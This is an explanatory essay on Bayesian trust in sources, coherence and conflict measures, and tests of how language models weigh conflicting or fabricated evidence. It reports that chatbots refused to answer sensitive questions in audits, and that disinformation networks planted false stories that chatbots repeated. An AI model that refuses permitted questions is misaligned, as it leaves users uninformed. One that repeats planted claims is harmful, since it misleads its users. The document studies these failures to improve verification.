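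Suppose her average trust in the source starts at 0.67, with higher reliabilities more probable than lower ones. One claim with a prior of 0.01 lowers her trust to 0.50, and a second such claim on another matter lowers it to 0.40. From then on, she will treat whatever the source says as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues call such a source "anti-reliable". Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't allow for this, because a source in it is at worst uninformative.

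Neither model can show whether a source said something implausible out of ignorance or to serve an interest, so *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* uses two separate quantities.

### When the receiver's prior is out of date

The calculation about the expert and the guesser is valid, but its result can mislead if the prior is wrong. Suppose the receiver gives the claim a prior of 0.01, but it is true because the world has changed since she last looked. She hears from 100 experts and 100 guessers, and judges each one separately. Ninety-nine experts and about 50 guessers assert the claim, and she lowers her probability that each of them is an expert to 4%. One mistaken expert and the other 50 guessers deny it, and she raises her probability for each of them to 66%, so she now trusts 50 guessers and only one expert.

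A receiver with the chatbots' outdated information about Venezuela would have made this mistake on the morning of the raid. The more reliable a newspaper was, the more likely it was to report Maduro's capture, and so the more likely she was to stop trusting it.

The damage also extends to other subjects if she assumes that a source is equally reliable on all of them. Suppose the source now makes a claim about which she has no opinion, so her prior is 0.5. If she knew nothing about the source, she would give the claim a probability of 75%. She gives it 81% if the source's previous claim had a prior of 0.9, but only 52% if that claim had a prior of 0.01.

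Trust in a source that makes an improbable claim can recover when other sources independently report the same claim, but not if the receiver stops listening after the first report. In the example, the first source's probability of being an expert falls to 0.04, then rises as others agree, reaching 0.58 once six sources have made the claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested Bovens and Hartmann's model on people and found support for it, including the initial fall in trust.

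### What people do

Collins and colleagues asked people to rate claims and sources on scales from 0 to 10. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and a more expected version recommended drinking plenty of fluids. The researchers told some participants that the source, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist and told others that he was a drug addict. Some participants rated the claim before and after learning who made it, and others rated Michael before and after hearing his claim. The table shows the average changes in ratings across all topics, in a first study with mostly Swedish participants and a repeat with online workers.

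| What changed | First study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

People believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source, which Olsson's model allows and Bovens and Hartmann's does not. In both the first study and its replication, they trusted a source more after it made an expected claim. Their trust clearly fell after an unexpected claim in the first study, but the replication was inconclusive on this point.

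A further experiment tested 416 people without mentioning reliability. Participants read that Michael had told someone about either the valium or the drinks, and that he later made a claim about a new medicine, which they had no way to judge. They found this second claim 0.64 points less convincing on average if the first had been unexpected. Nearly all of the difference came from the unexpected claim lowering trust, as in the calculation above, where trust had much further to fall than to rise. However, the fall compared with people who read no first claim narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for a clear effect.

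The participants did not know that the unexpected claims were false, so Collins and colleagues say that people were keeping a "likely track record". People can do this for far more sources than they could check. Collins and colleagues expect this to divide people, because two groups who disagree will each find the other's sources unreliable.

### What happens when everyone does it

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to test whether this habit makes beliefs more accurate. It compared an agent that revises its trust by Olsson's rules with one that always assumes a reliability of 0.66. Each agent received ten reports from a single source. The two agents' beliefs were about equally accurate, and the one that revised its trust did slightly worse when the source was better than chance. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating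 of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls these results "disastrous".

Neither agent could cope with a source that always lied. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but an agent that begins with some trust will believe the first lie a little. Each further lie then matches what the agent already believes, so its trust in the source grows.

The order of the reports also matters when an agent revises its trust in the source. If trust is fixed, three reports for a claim and three against it cancel out in any order. But an agent that begins undecided and revises its trust by Olsson's rules after every report ends up 56% confident in the claim if the three favourable reports come first, and 44% confident if they come last. The early reports shape its belief, so it trusts the source less when later reports contradict them.

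The 2024 simulations put 30 to 90 such agents in a network, where each could receive evidence from the world and messages from its neighbours. Every agent also had a "shadow", which received the same evidence but never communicated. Revising trust again had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on polarisation. Hahn and colleagues counted a network as polarised if one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Among the shadows, this happened only if they revised their trust, even though no agent had any motive except accuracy. Communication and larger networks both made it more common.

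In the simulations, judging a source by what it says sometimes helped. Von Sydow and colleagues report that agents who began with the correct base rate for the claim did somewhat better by revising their trust. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, likewise finds that the strategy helps only if background knowledge is accurate enough. But someone with accurate background knowledge has less need of the source, so the strategy is weakest where new information would be most useful. The agents also assumed that all their sources were independent, which becomes less true the more they talk to each other.

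### How skilled judges find out about a source

Young children discount what untrustworthy or ignorant people tell them, as Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) note in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*. In 2007 the psychologist Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues had three- and four-year-olds watch two adults name familiar objects, with one adult making more mistakes than the other. The adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen, and the children had to choose between the names. Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate adult even when she had been right 75% of the time and the other adult 25%. Three-year-olds did so reliably only if one adult had made no mistakes.

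The children already knew what a ball or a cup is called, so they could compare the adults' answers with the truth. They then used this track record to judge the adults' answers to a question they could not answer themselves. The new names were equally plausible in both cases.

Adults rarely have checked answers to test a website against, but they can ask what others know about it. In a 2019 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on two professional-looking sites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away in 2002 over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex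 couples.

All the fact-checkers judged the Academy to be the more reliable source, compared with half the historians and a fifth of the students. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page, where they looked at its layout, references and logo or considered whether the argument made sense. The fact-checkers soon left it and opened new tabs to find out who the two organisations were and what others had written about them, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in less time.

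The historians were experts at evaluating documents, so skill with content was not enough. The publisher of a page controls its wording, references and design, but has much less control over what others have written about the publisher. Lateral reading relies on reputation, which can be wrong, and it helps most with organisations that someone has already written about.

### Models that recognise the better source

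A language model could do something similar if a system gave it each source's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models would use such records. They built 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting reports and ran them on 13 models. In the central test, two sources supported different answers. One source had been correct in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two histories and changed nothing else.

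The researchers measured how much more often the model chose B when B's source had the better record. This difference is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the source with the better record, and zero for one that ignores the record. In separate requests, they asked the model which source had the better record. The table shows the results for eight models, and how much their choices changed when the researchers altered the order of the reports in the text or the time of an event.

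| Model | Recognised the better source | Histories swapped | Text order | Event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 | 52.3 |
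| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 | 44.2 |

All eight models could tell which source was better, but the sources' records changed their choices by between 0 and 100 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the order of the reports mattered about sixty times as much as the records. The effect of the records stayed at 0.7 points in the scenarios where the model had identified the better source both times, so occasional mistakes in reading the records don't explain its failure to use them.

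Zhang and colleagues do not call any answer correct in this test, because the evidence does not settle the question. But they matched the two reports in quality, timing and origin, so the histories were the only relevant difference. The estimate at the start of this section puts the sources' reliabilities at 80% and 50%. Someone who thought A and B equally likely beforehand should therefore give odds of four to one on the answer from the more reliable source. Always choosing the more probable answer would produce a change of 100 points.

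A model that responds weakly to history can still respond to other evidence. GPT-5.4 changed its choices by 70 points depending on whether reports came from independent observations. When a trusted record settled the question, all eight models in the table were right at least 96% of the time, so a test with a verified answer would have missed most of these differences.

The researchers next tried to make three Qwen models use the records, without giving them any new evidence. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping histories from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for how to weigh evidence brought the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the third, a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, the effect never rose above 0.6 points.

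At least some models can use a source's record if the prompt presents it clearly and explains how to use it. That is encouraging for designers of RAG systems, but these prompts stated every source's record in plain figures, and retrieved web pages rarely come with such a record.

### Impossible numbers in a credible style

Without a record, a reader may fall back on whether a source sounds competent. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how far six language models do this, in over a million trials. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four people gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. In the main comparisons, one person, usually an analyst, disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied how this person supported their estimate.

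In one version, the analyst described a sensible method and gave valid statistics. In another, the analyst described the same method but gave impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide, and a width of 0.06 points would need a sample of around eight million.

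Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model's estimate matched the average of the others and 1 means that it matched the analyst's. The analyst already had a strong influence when giving a sensible method with no statistics. Adding valid statistics increased that influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. Impossible statistics should not have increased it, and arguably should have reduced it, since a person who reports an impossible interval has either made a serious mistake or invented it.

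Jargon from the wrong field influenced the models hardly more than a bare claim did, so sounding technical was not enough. The models seem to have responded to the sound of a competent analysis without checking whether its numbers were possible.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on an impossible p-value in the marketing scenario, and they also criticised every valid claim. In the group chat, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of trials. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Something seems off" about one interval but still decided to give the analyst significant weight.

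Pradhan and Goley also used probes on two of the models. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. When the message stood alone, probes could usually distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, even in a scenario they had not been trained on. In the group chat, they did little better than chance, though similar probes could still distinguish a sensible method from nonsense there. This suggests that the models did not check the numbers in the chat, rather than checking them and ignoring the result.

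The researchers then tried three warnings. The first, a general instruction to think critically, made little difference. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third listed the exact checks that would expose the errors. The table gives the analyst's influence with valid statistics, then with impossible ones.

| Model | No warning | Told to verify statistics | Given the exact checks |
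|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.50, 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40, 0.39 | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.52, 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.54, 0.26 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.46 | 0.81, 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produced blanket scepticism instead of discernment, the ability to believe true items more than false ones. That fairly describes how the instruction to verify statistics affected most of the models. Sonnet's trust in valid and impossible statistics, for instance, fell by similar amounts. But the conclusion is too negative about Opus, whose trust fell much more for impossible statistics than for valid ones.

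The exact checks improved discernment in all six models, widening the gap between valid and impossible statistics. But the two larger Claude models also gave much less credence to sound evidence, while Qwen and OLMo gave more credence to the impossible statistics than before. Writing such a list of checks also requires knowing the errors in advance. The models easily found the impossible interval when they saw it alone, so a system might do better to check each source's message separately before combining them, though the experiment did not test this.

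### Weighting retrieved documents by their source

Most RAG systems choose documents for their relevance and then treat them alike. In May 2024 Google's search returned advice to put glue in pizza sauce, which Pham and Tran trace to a joke in a forum thread. The joke was relevant to the question, but the system also needed to account for a forum thread being a poor source of cooking advice.

Pham and Tran show why no fixed policy can replace that knowledge. A system that always follows its documents might score 70 when they are right and −60 when they are wrong, which is typical of the methods they tested. It would average 57 if 90% of the documents were right, but only 5 if half were. A system that ignores its documents has the opposite problem. Pham and Tran's own system adjusts its answers according to the operator's estimate of how often the documents are right. Given the true figure,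 it roughly matched or beat the best rival at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. But the operator has to know that figure, and the same figure applies to every document in the collection, including the jokes.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, a 2024 paper by Jeongyeon Hwang and colleagues, describes a way to estimate a separate figure for each source without any labelled answers. It works in a loop:

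1. The system puts a set of questions to every source and collects the answers.
2. It takes a vote on each question and provisionally treats the winning answer as true.
3. It estimates each source's reliability from how often that source gave the winning answers.
4. It repeats the vote, giving more weight to the more reliable sources, until the estimates settle.

When a user asks a question, the system consults only a few reliable and relevant sources and takes a weighted vote of their answers. Hwang and colleagues found that this worked better than methods that ignore differences between sources.

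Weighting sources by their reliability can reverse a majority vote. For a yes-or-no question and independent sources, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives a source with reliability *r* an ideal weight of log₂ [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)]. A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.17 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.58 bits. If one source of the first kind says "yes" and three of the second kind say "no", a simple vote gives "no" by three to one. The weighted vote gives "yes" by 3.17 bits to 1.75, which makes "yes" about 73% likely if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

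Unlike a surprisal filter, this method can accept a claim from a reliable source even if the model assigns it a very low probability. It also avoids judging sources by the model's own outdated beliefs, because it compares the sources with each other. But if most of them share an error, the method will raise the scores of those that repeat it and lower the score of the one that is right. A single score per source also hides how reliability varies by subject, and it is little help in judging a page that an attacker has just added to a site with an excellent record.

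## Agreement with other evidence

A page that an attacker has just added to a trusted site benefits from the site's good record, but its claims still have to agree with other evidence. If the page recommends ten times the dose of a drug that three other references give, at least one of the four is wrong, even if all four read well. Checking for such conflicts differs from testing surprisal because it compares pieces of evidence with each other. Two findings can strongly support each other even if both are very improbable, or be hard to reconcile even if both are ordinary.

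### A measure of conflict

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a way to calculate this for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every state of its direct causes. Findings from a single coherent case, they reasoned, should be more probable together than they would be if they were unrelated. They therefore defined

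conflict(x, y) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) ÷ P(x and y)]

A positive value is a sign of possible conflict, and a negative value means the findings support each other. With more than two findings, the numerator is the product of all their separate probabilities.

Conflict is also the surprisal of the findings together minus the sum of their separate surprisals. The table compares two pairs of findings.

| | Probability of each finding | Probability of both | Surprisal of both | Conflict |
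|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.01 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits | −5.6 bits |
| Pair B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | +4.6 bits |

Pair A could be two rare symptoms of one rare disease. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in one patient in 10,000, but they occur together in one in 200. Each finding in pair B occurs half the time. If they were unrelated, they would occur together a quarter of the time, but they do so only once in a hundred. A surprisal filter would rank pair A as more suspicious, although it is pair B that probably contains a mistake.

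In 1999 the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed the reciprocal of the same fraction as a measure of how coherent a set of beliefs is. Conflict is the negative logarithm of his measure, which is 50 for pair A and 0.04 for pair B.

For two pieces of text, the formula can also take this form:

conflict(x, y) = surprisal(y | x) − surprisal(y)

This is the amount by which reading *x* makes *y* more surprising. A language model could estimate it by scoring a claim with and without the evidence. Lee and colleagues' test of pandemic claims used only the score with evidence, so a claim with rare words could score badly even if the evidence supported it. Subtracting the score without evidence would reduce that problem, as in Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice tests.

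Jensen and colleagues illustrate their measure with an example in which Sherlock Holmes has a burglar alarm that earthquakes sometimes set off. He installs a seismometer, which should register large vibrations if anyone is walking around the house. Dr Watson phones to say that the alarm is ringing, and the seismometer shows no vibration. Neither finding is remarkable on its own (in this example the chance of a burglary is 50%), but the conflict between them is 4.5 bits.

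Holmes would not discover the problem through ordinary updating, because the network will produce a new probability of a burglary unless the findings are impossible together. Kjærulff (2005), in *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, adds that conflicting findings can cancel each other's effect on a hypothesis, which would leave Holmes with an unremarkable probability.

The measure helped find an input error in a test of MUNIN, a medical diagnosis system. Jensen and colleagues asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the network, for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle. They expected little conflict and got 23.3 bits. The total splits into the conflict within each group of findings and the conflict between groups, so they could trace most of it to one part of the network. Andreassen then saw that he had given them 200 microvolts for a value that should have been 540. After the correction,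 the conflict fell to −1.5.

This was an honest error by the person who knew the network best, so checking the source's reliability would not have caught it. Comparing an observation with other evidence generally works because, as Kjærulff explains, a flawed observation tends to disagree with the sound ones. This holds when the error arises independently of the other evidence, but a liar who has seen the other findings can choose a value that agrees with them.

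### Rare cases and bad data

A high conflict can also mean that all the data are right and the model is wrong. Jensen and colleagues imagine a system that monitors pregnancies through blood tests and receives a man's blood. The readings may be accurate, but the system's network covers only conditions relevant to pregnant women. Nobody can distinguish this case from a faulty test using the network's probabilities alone. A chatbot that found the news of Maduro's capture in conflict with everything it had learned was in a similar position.

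One way forward is to look for a hypothesis that would make the findings fit together. Suppose Holmes adds floods to his network, with a prior of one in a thousand. A flood could set off the alarm without shaking the seismometer. The conflict between the two findings is still 4.5 bits, because floods are too rare to make the combination common. Jensen and colleagues show that a hypothesis *H* can explain a conflict away if the findings raise its probability by more than the conflict:

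log₂ [P(H | findings) ÷ P(H)] > conflict

In Holmes's case the left-hand side is 5.6 bits, so a flood passes the test.

But 5.6 bits is only a 48-fold increase, which takes the probability of a flood from 0.1% to about 5%. Passing the test makes a flood worth checking for, but doesn't establish that one happened. When Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability rises to 84%.

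So a rare but genuine case usually leaves some further trace to look for, such as the rain. When the data are bad, a correction tends to remove the conflict and leave findings that need no exotic explanation, as one correction did in MUNIN. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the flood. MUNIN's designers had tried to avoid this problem by adding a catch-all state called "other", but a symptom's probability under "other" is hard to estimate without knowing what "other" stands for.

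### Witnesses who agree

Agreement between independent witnesses can make an improbable claim almost certain, even if each witness is poor. Suppose that one of 1,000 suspects committed a crime, and that all were equally likely to have done it. Each witness is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the 999 innocent suspects at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.5. A second witness, who has had no contact with the first, also names Smith. There are two ways this could happen:

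- Both witnesses are right. The probability is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.
- Both are wrong and happen to pick the same innocent person. The probability is 1/4 × 1/999, or about 1 in 4,000.

The odds are 999 to 1 that Smith is guilty, a probability of about 0.999. If there had been only two suspects, two mistaken witnesses would have to name the same person. The probability that both witnesses were right would then be 1/4, the same as the probability that both were wrong, so their agreement would leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.5.

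With *n* suspects, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 − 1/*n*, compared with 1/*n* before anyone spoke. The less probable the accusation was initially, the more belief it deserves once both witnesses have made it, whereas a surprisal filter would give it less.

*Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses what it calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in a similar way, and Olsson objected in *Corroborating Testimony, Probability and Surprise* (2002). Olsson took Cohen to hold that less probable information always deserves more confidence when two witnesses agree on it, and found only a little truth in that claim.

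Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002), in *Too odd (not) to be true?*, replied that there is much more truth in Cohen's view than Olsson allowed. The witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the standard sense, and with properly independent witnesses the effect is robust enough to take seriously. They also doubted that Cohen had meant a claim as sweeping as the one Olsson attributed to him.

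A second dispute was over whether witnesses also *corroborate* improbable information more strongly, meaning that they raise its probability by more. Bovens and colleagues pointed out that the answer depends on how the rise is measured. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is larger than one from 0.01 to 0.2 if we subtract the probabilities, but smaller if we divide them. Olsson accepted that they had improved the model but maintained that their defence of Cohen failed.

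Cohen's principle can't hold in every case. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and the rest are black, and two independent witnesses, each right 90% of the time, say that someone drew the white one. If the urn holds 10 balls, their report has a 90% chance of being true. With 100 balls the chance is 45%, and with 1,000 it is 7.5%. The report becomes less credible as the white ball becomes rarer, because two witnesses who both mistake a black ball will always agree that it was white.

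*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) distinguishes stories that are improbable only because they are specific from stories that are improbable "by type". A story about meeting a neighbour called June walking a collie called Daisy is the first kind, because any other story with as much detail would be about as improbable. If Daisy is an elephant, the story is improbable by type. Too-odd reasoning works for the collie story, but the elephant story needs more or better witnesses, who could still make it credible. In the urn with 1,000 balls, each witness who says "white" multiplies the odds of white by nine, so four witnesses would make it 87% likely.

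Witnesses can also contradict each other. In McGrew's example, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and each witness is right 75% of the time. The first witness says ticket 1 won, so ticket 1 now has a 75% chance of being the winner. The second, who doesn't know what the first said, says ticket 2 won. Tickets 1 and 2 are then equally likely, at 43% each, and the other 98 tickets share the remaining 14%.

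The order of the reports makes no difference. Someone who rejected the second report because it conflicted with what they already believed would have been just as confident of ticket 2 if they had heard the witnesses in reverse order. A third independent witness would help far more than any amount of thought about the first two. If the third also names ticket 1, the probability of ticket 1 rises to 99.6%.

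### Copies and coordinated stories

All this depends on the witnesses being independent, and even a small chance of copying weakens their agreement as evidence by a surprising amount. Suppose that in the case with 1,000 suspects, the second witness sometimes repeats what the first one said.

| Chance that the second witness copies | Probability that the suspect they both name is guilty |
|---|---|
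| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

A 1% chance that one witness copied another raises the probability of a false accusation from 0.1% to 2%. Independent witnesses almost never make the same mistake, so even occasional copying accounts for most shared mistakes. Beyond a certain point, finding out whether two sources are connected is more useful than finding a more reliable source.

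In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways witnesses can fail to be independent. In their murder case, one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another says the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third says the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but the witnesses may have met beforehand and invented the story. Or they may all have seen only the jacket, with two of them guessing at the knife and the affair and reporting their guesses as facts. In the second case, nobody is lying or copying anyone's words, so comparing their statements might not reveal the problem.

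News stories often share an origin in this way. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims. In its June 2025 audit, the false claim that chatbots repeated most widely was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran (NewsGuard, 2025). Reputable outlets had already repeated it, so a chatbot looking for confirmation could find several respectable pages that together were little better evidence than one.

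Some publishers deliberately make their sites look independent of one another. In 2024 NewsGuard described a Russian disinformation network of 167 websites that posed as local news outlets. A program that counts agreeing sites would treat them as 167 independent sources. Euronews (2025) reported on a test that used a fabricated story in which a Moldovan politician, Igor Grosu, compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The forgery imitated a Romanian news outlet and included AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated the story as fact, and several of them cited sites in a pro-Russian network called Pravda.

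Exact copies are the easiest to catch because a program can find matching text. Reworded copies get past that check, and Kawada and Kellis's results suggest that they may also persuade models more than exact ones.

A single author can also make a text as coherent as they like. The clues in a detective novel fit together better than the evidence in most police files, and they would support each other strongly by the conflict measure. Their agreement is no reason to believe the novel, because one person chose all the clues.

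### Why coherence needs credible sources

Philosophers have proved some limits on how much agreement can support a claim, even when the witnesses are independent. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, traces the debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 described several rather unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Lewis thought their agreement could make the story highly probable, provided that each report was some evidence by itself. In 1985 Laurence BonJour argued that the individual reports didn't need to be evidence by themselves, because if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth.

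Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that BonJour's claim fails on a natural reading. If a single report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, its likelihood ratio is 1. We combine independent reports by multiplying their likelihood ratios, so any number of such reports still gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. Erik Olsson extended the result to cases where the receiver is unsure how reliable the witnesses are, and concluded that "coherence cannot generate credibility from scratch when applied to independent data."

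Witnesses who are right half the time do no better than chance when there are two suspects, so their agreement is worthless as evidence. With 1,000 suspects, the same witnesses do far better than chance, and a single report has a likelihood ratio of 999.

Poston is not convinced that this refutes BonJour. He uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that finds the set of claims that best satisfies a list of explanatory links. With one witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the report equally well. With several witnesses, truthfulness is the better explanation because it also explains why they agree.

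This captures how people reason about agreement, but it probably doesn't show that agreement can give credibility to reports that had none. Truthfulness is a better explanation of agreement only if truthful witnesses agree more often than misleading ones do. If that is because misleading witnesses would tell many different false stories, each report already had some credibility before anyone noticed the agreement. BonJour's witnesses may therefore have been more credible from the start than he supposed.

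Bovens and Hartmann show a different negative result. No single coherence score can always rank stories by how much belief they deserve, even if the stories were equally probable beforehand and each claim comes from an independent, equally reliable witness.

| | All three true | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Story B | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

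These are the probabilities before anyone reports. If witnesses are ten times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, Bovens and Hartmann's formula gives story A a 76% chance of being wholly true and story B a 79% chance. If they are only twice as likely, the chances are 30% for story A and 28% for story B. Good witnesses rarely make even one mistake, so the result depends mostly on the prior probability that exactly one claim is false, which favours story B. Poor witnesses could easily be wrong about two claims, which counts against story B.

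The question of which story is more coherent therefore has no single answer that is useful at every level of witness reliability. Bovens and Hartmann accept this and offer only a partial ranking, in which some pairs of stories are not comparable. A filter that computes a coherence score from the texts alone therefore still needs an estimate of how reliable the sources are.

### Checking a claim against evidence

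Fact-checkers, and the programs that imitate them, combine these considerations in roughly four steps:

1. **Isolate the claim.** A post might say that Keir Starmer has banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK for saying that the country had lost its moral compass. It contains three claims: that Mamdani is the mayor, that Starmer banned him, and that he made the remark. Only the first is true.
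2. **Retrieve evidence.** The checker looks for documents that would settle each claim, such as a government statement or a transcript. Searching for the post's own words tends to bring up other copies of the post.
3. **Compare.** For each document, the checker decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Dates matter here, as do names and places.
4. **Judge.** The checker weighs the documents by the reliability and independence of their sources. The verdict can be that there is not enough evidence.

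Bovens and Hartmann point out that the apparent conflict within a message depends on how it is divided. Suppose that half of a population are men and 40% are unmarried, but only 10% are unmarried men. If one witness says that the culprit is a man and another says that the culprit is unmarried, their reports have a conflict of 1 bit. If a single witness says that the culprit is a bachelor, that report has nothing to conflict with. The surprisal of the description is 3.3 bits in both cases.

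In the last step, a search that finds nothing should count against a claim only if it would probably have found something were the claim true. If major news sites would have reported a raid on a capital city with 95% probability by the time of the search, finding no report divides the odds that it happened by 20. A system that hasn't searched has no such evidence and shouldn't change the odds. According to the Tow Center, this mistake led ChatGPT to deny Maduro's capture.

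A classifier given only the claim skips the middle two steps. It can learn that false claims often mention miracle cures or use many capital letters. But it has to classify "There is no COVID-19 vaccine" the same way before and after one exists.

Such classifiers can still score well in tests. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Tal Schuster and colleagues found that a classifier that was given no evidence did far better than chance on FEVER, the collection of altered Wikipedia sentences. The writers of the false claims had often used phrases such as "did not", and the classifier had learned to recognise them. Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which every claim appeared twice, once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so a classifier given only the claim can get at most half the answers right.

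Checking a message against evidence makes its style matter much less, which is why the medical knowledge graph caught well-written falsehoods. Lateral reading applies the same idea to a page's publisher. Neither helps much if the evidence is missing or comes from the people who planted the claim.

### How chatbots did in 2026

Two organisations published tests of chatbots on false claims in August 2026. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit using false claims favourable to China. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time, and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time.

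A chatbot can fail these audits without repeating the claim, because non-responses also count as failures. In NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, 11 chatbots gave 330 responses, of which 94 contained false information and 38 were non-responses, for a combined failure rate of 40%. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots mainly to the Chinese ones declining to answer on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Refusing to answer leaves the user uninformed, but it is a different fault from accepting a false claim.

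The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact ran a harder test, questioning chatbots just before it published its article on a claim and again afterwards. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several chatbots often made the same error, which Full Fact counted once. It did not give the total number of questions, so its error rate can't be calculated and compared with NewsGuard's 24%.

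Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error and dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. One Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

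Publishing the fact-check often corrected the chatbots' answers. Every chatbot that had accepted the Ryanair picture rejected it afterwards, and some answers on other claims cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

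OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. These are fair points about what ordinary users see. However, Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online, so its result doesn't show how the website would have done on the day a claim appeared.

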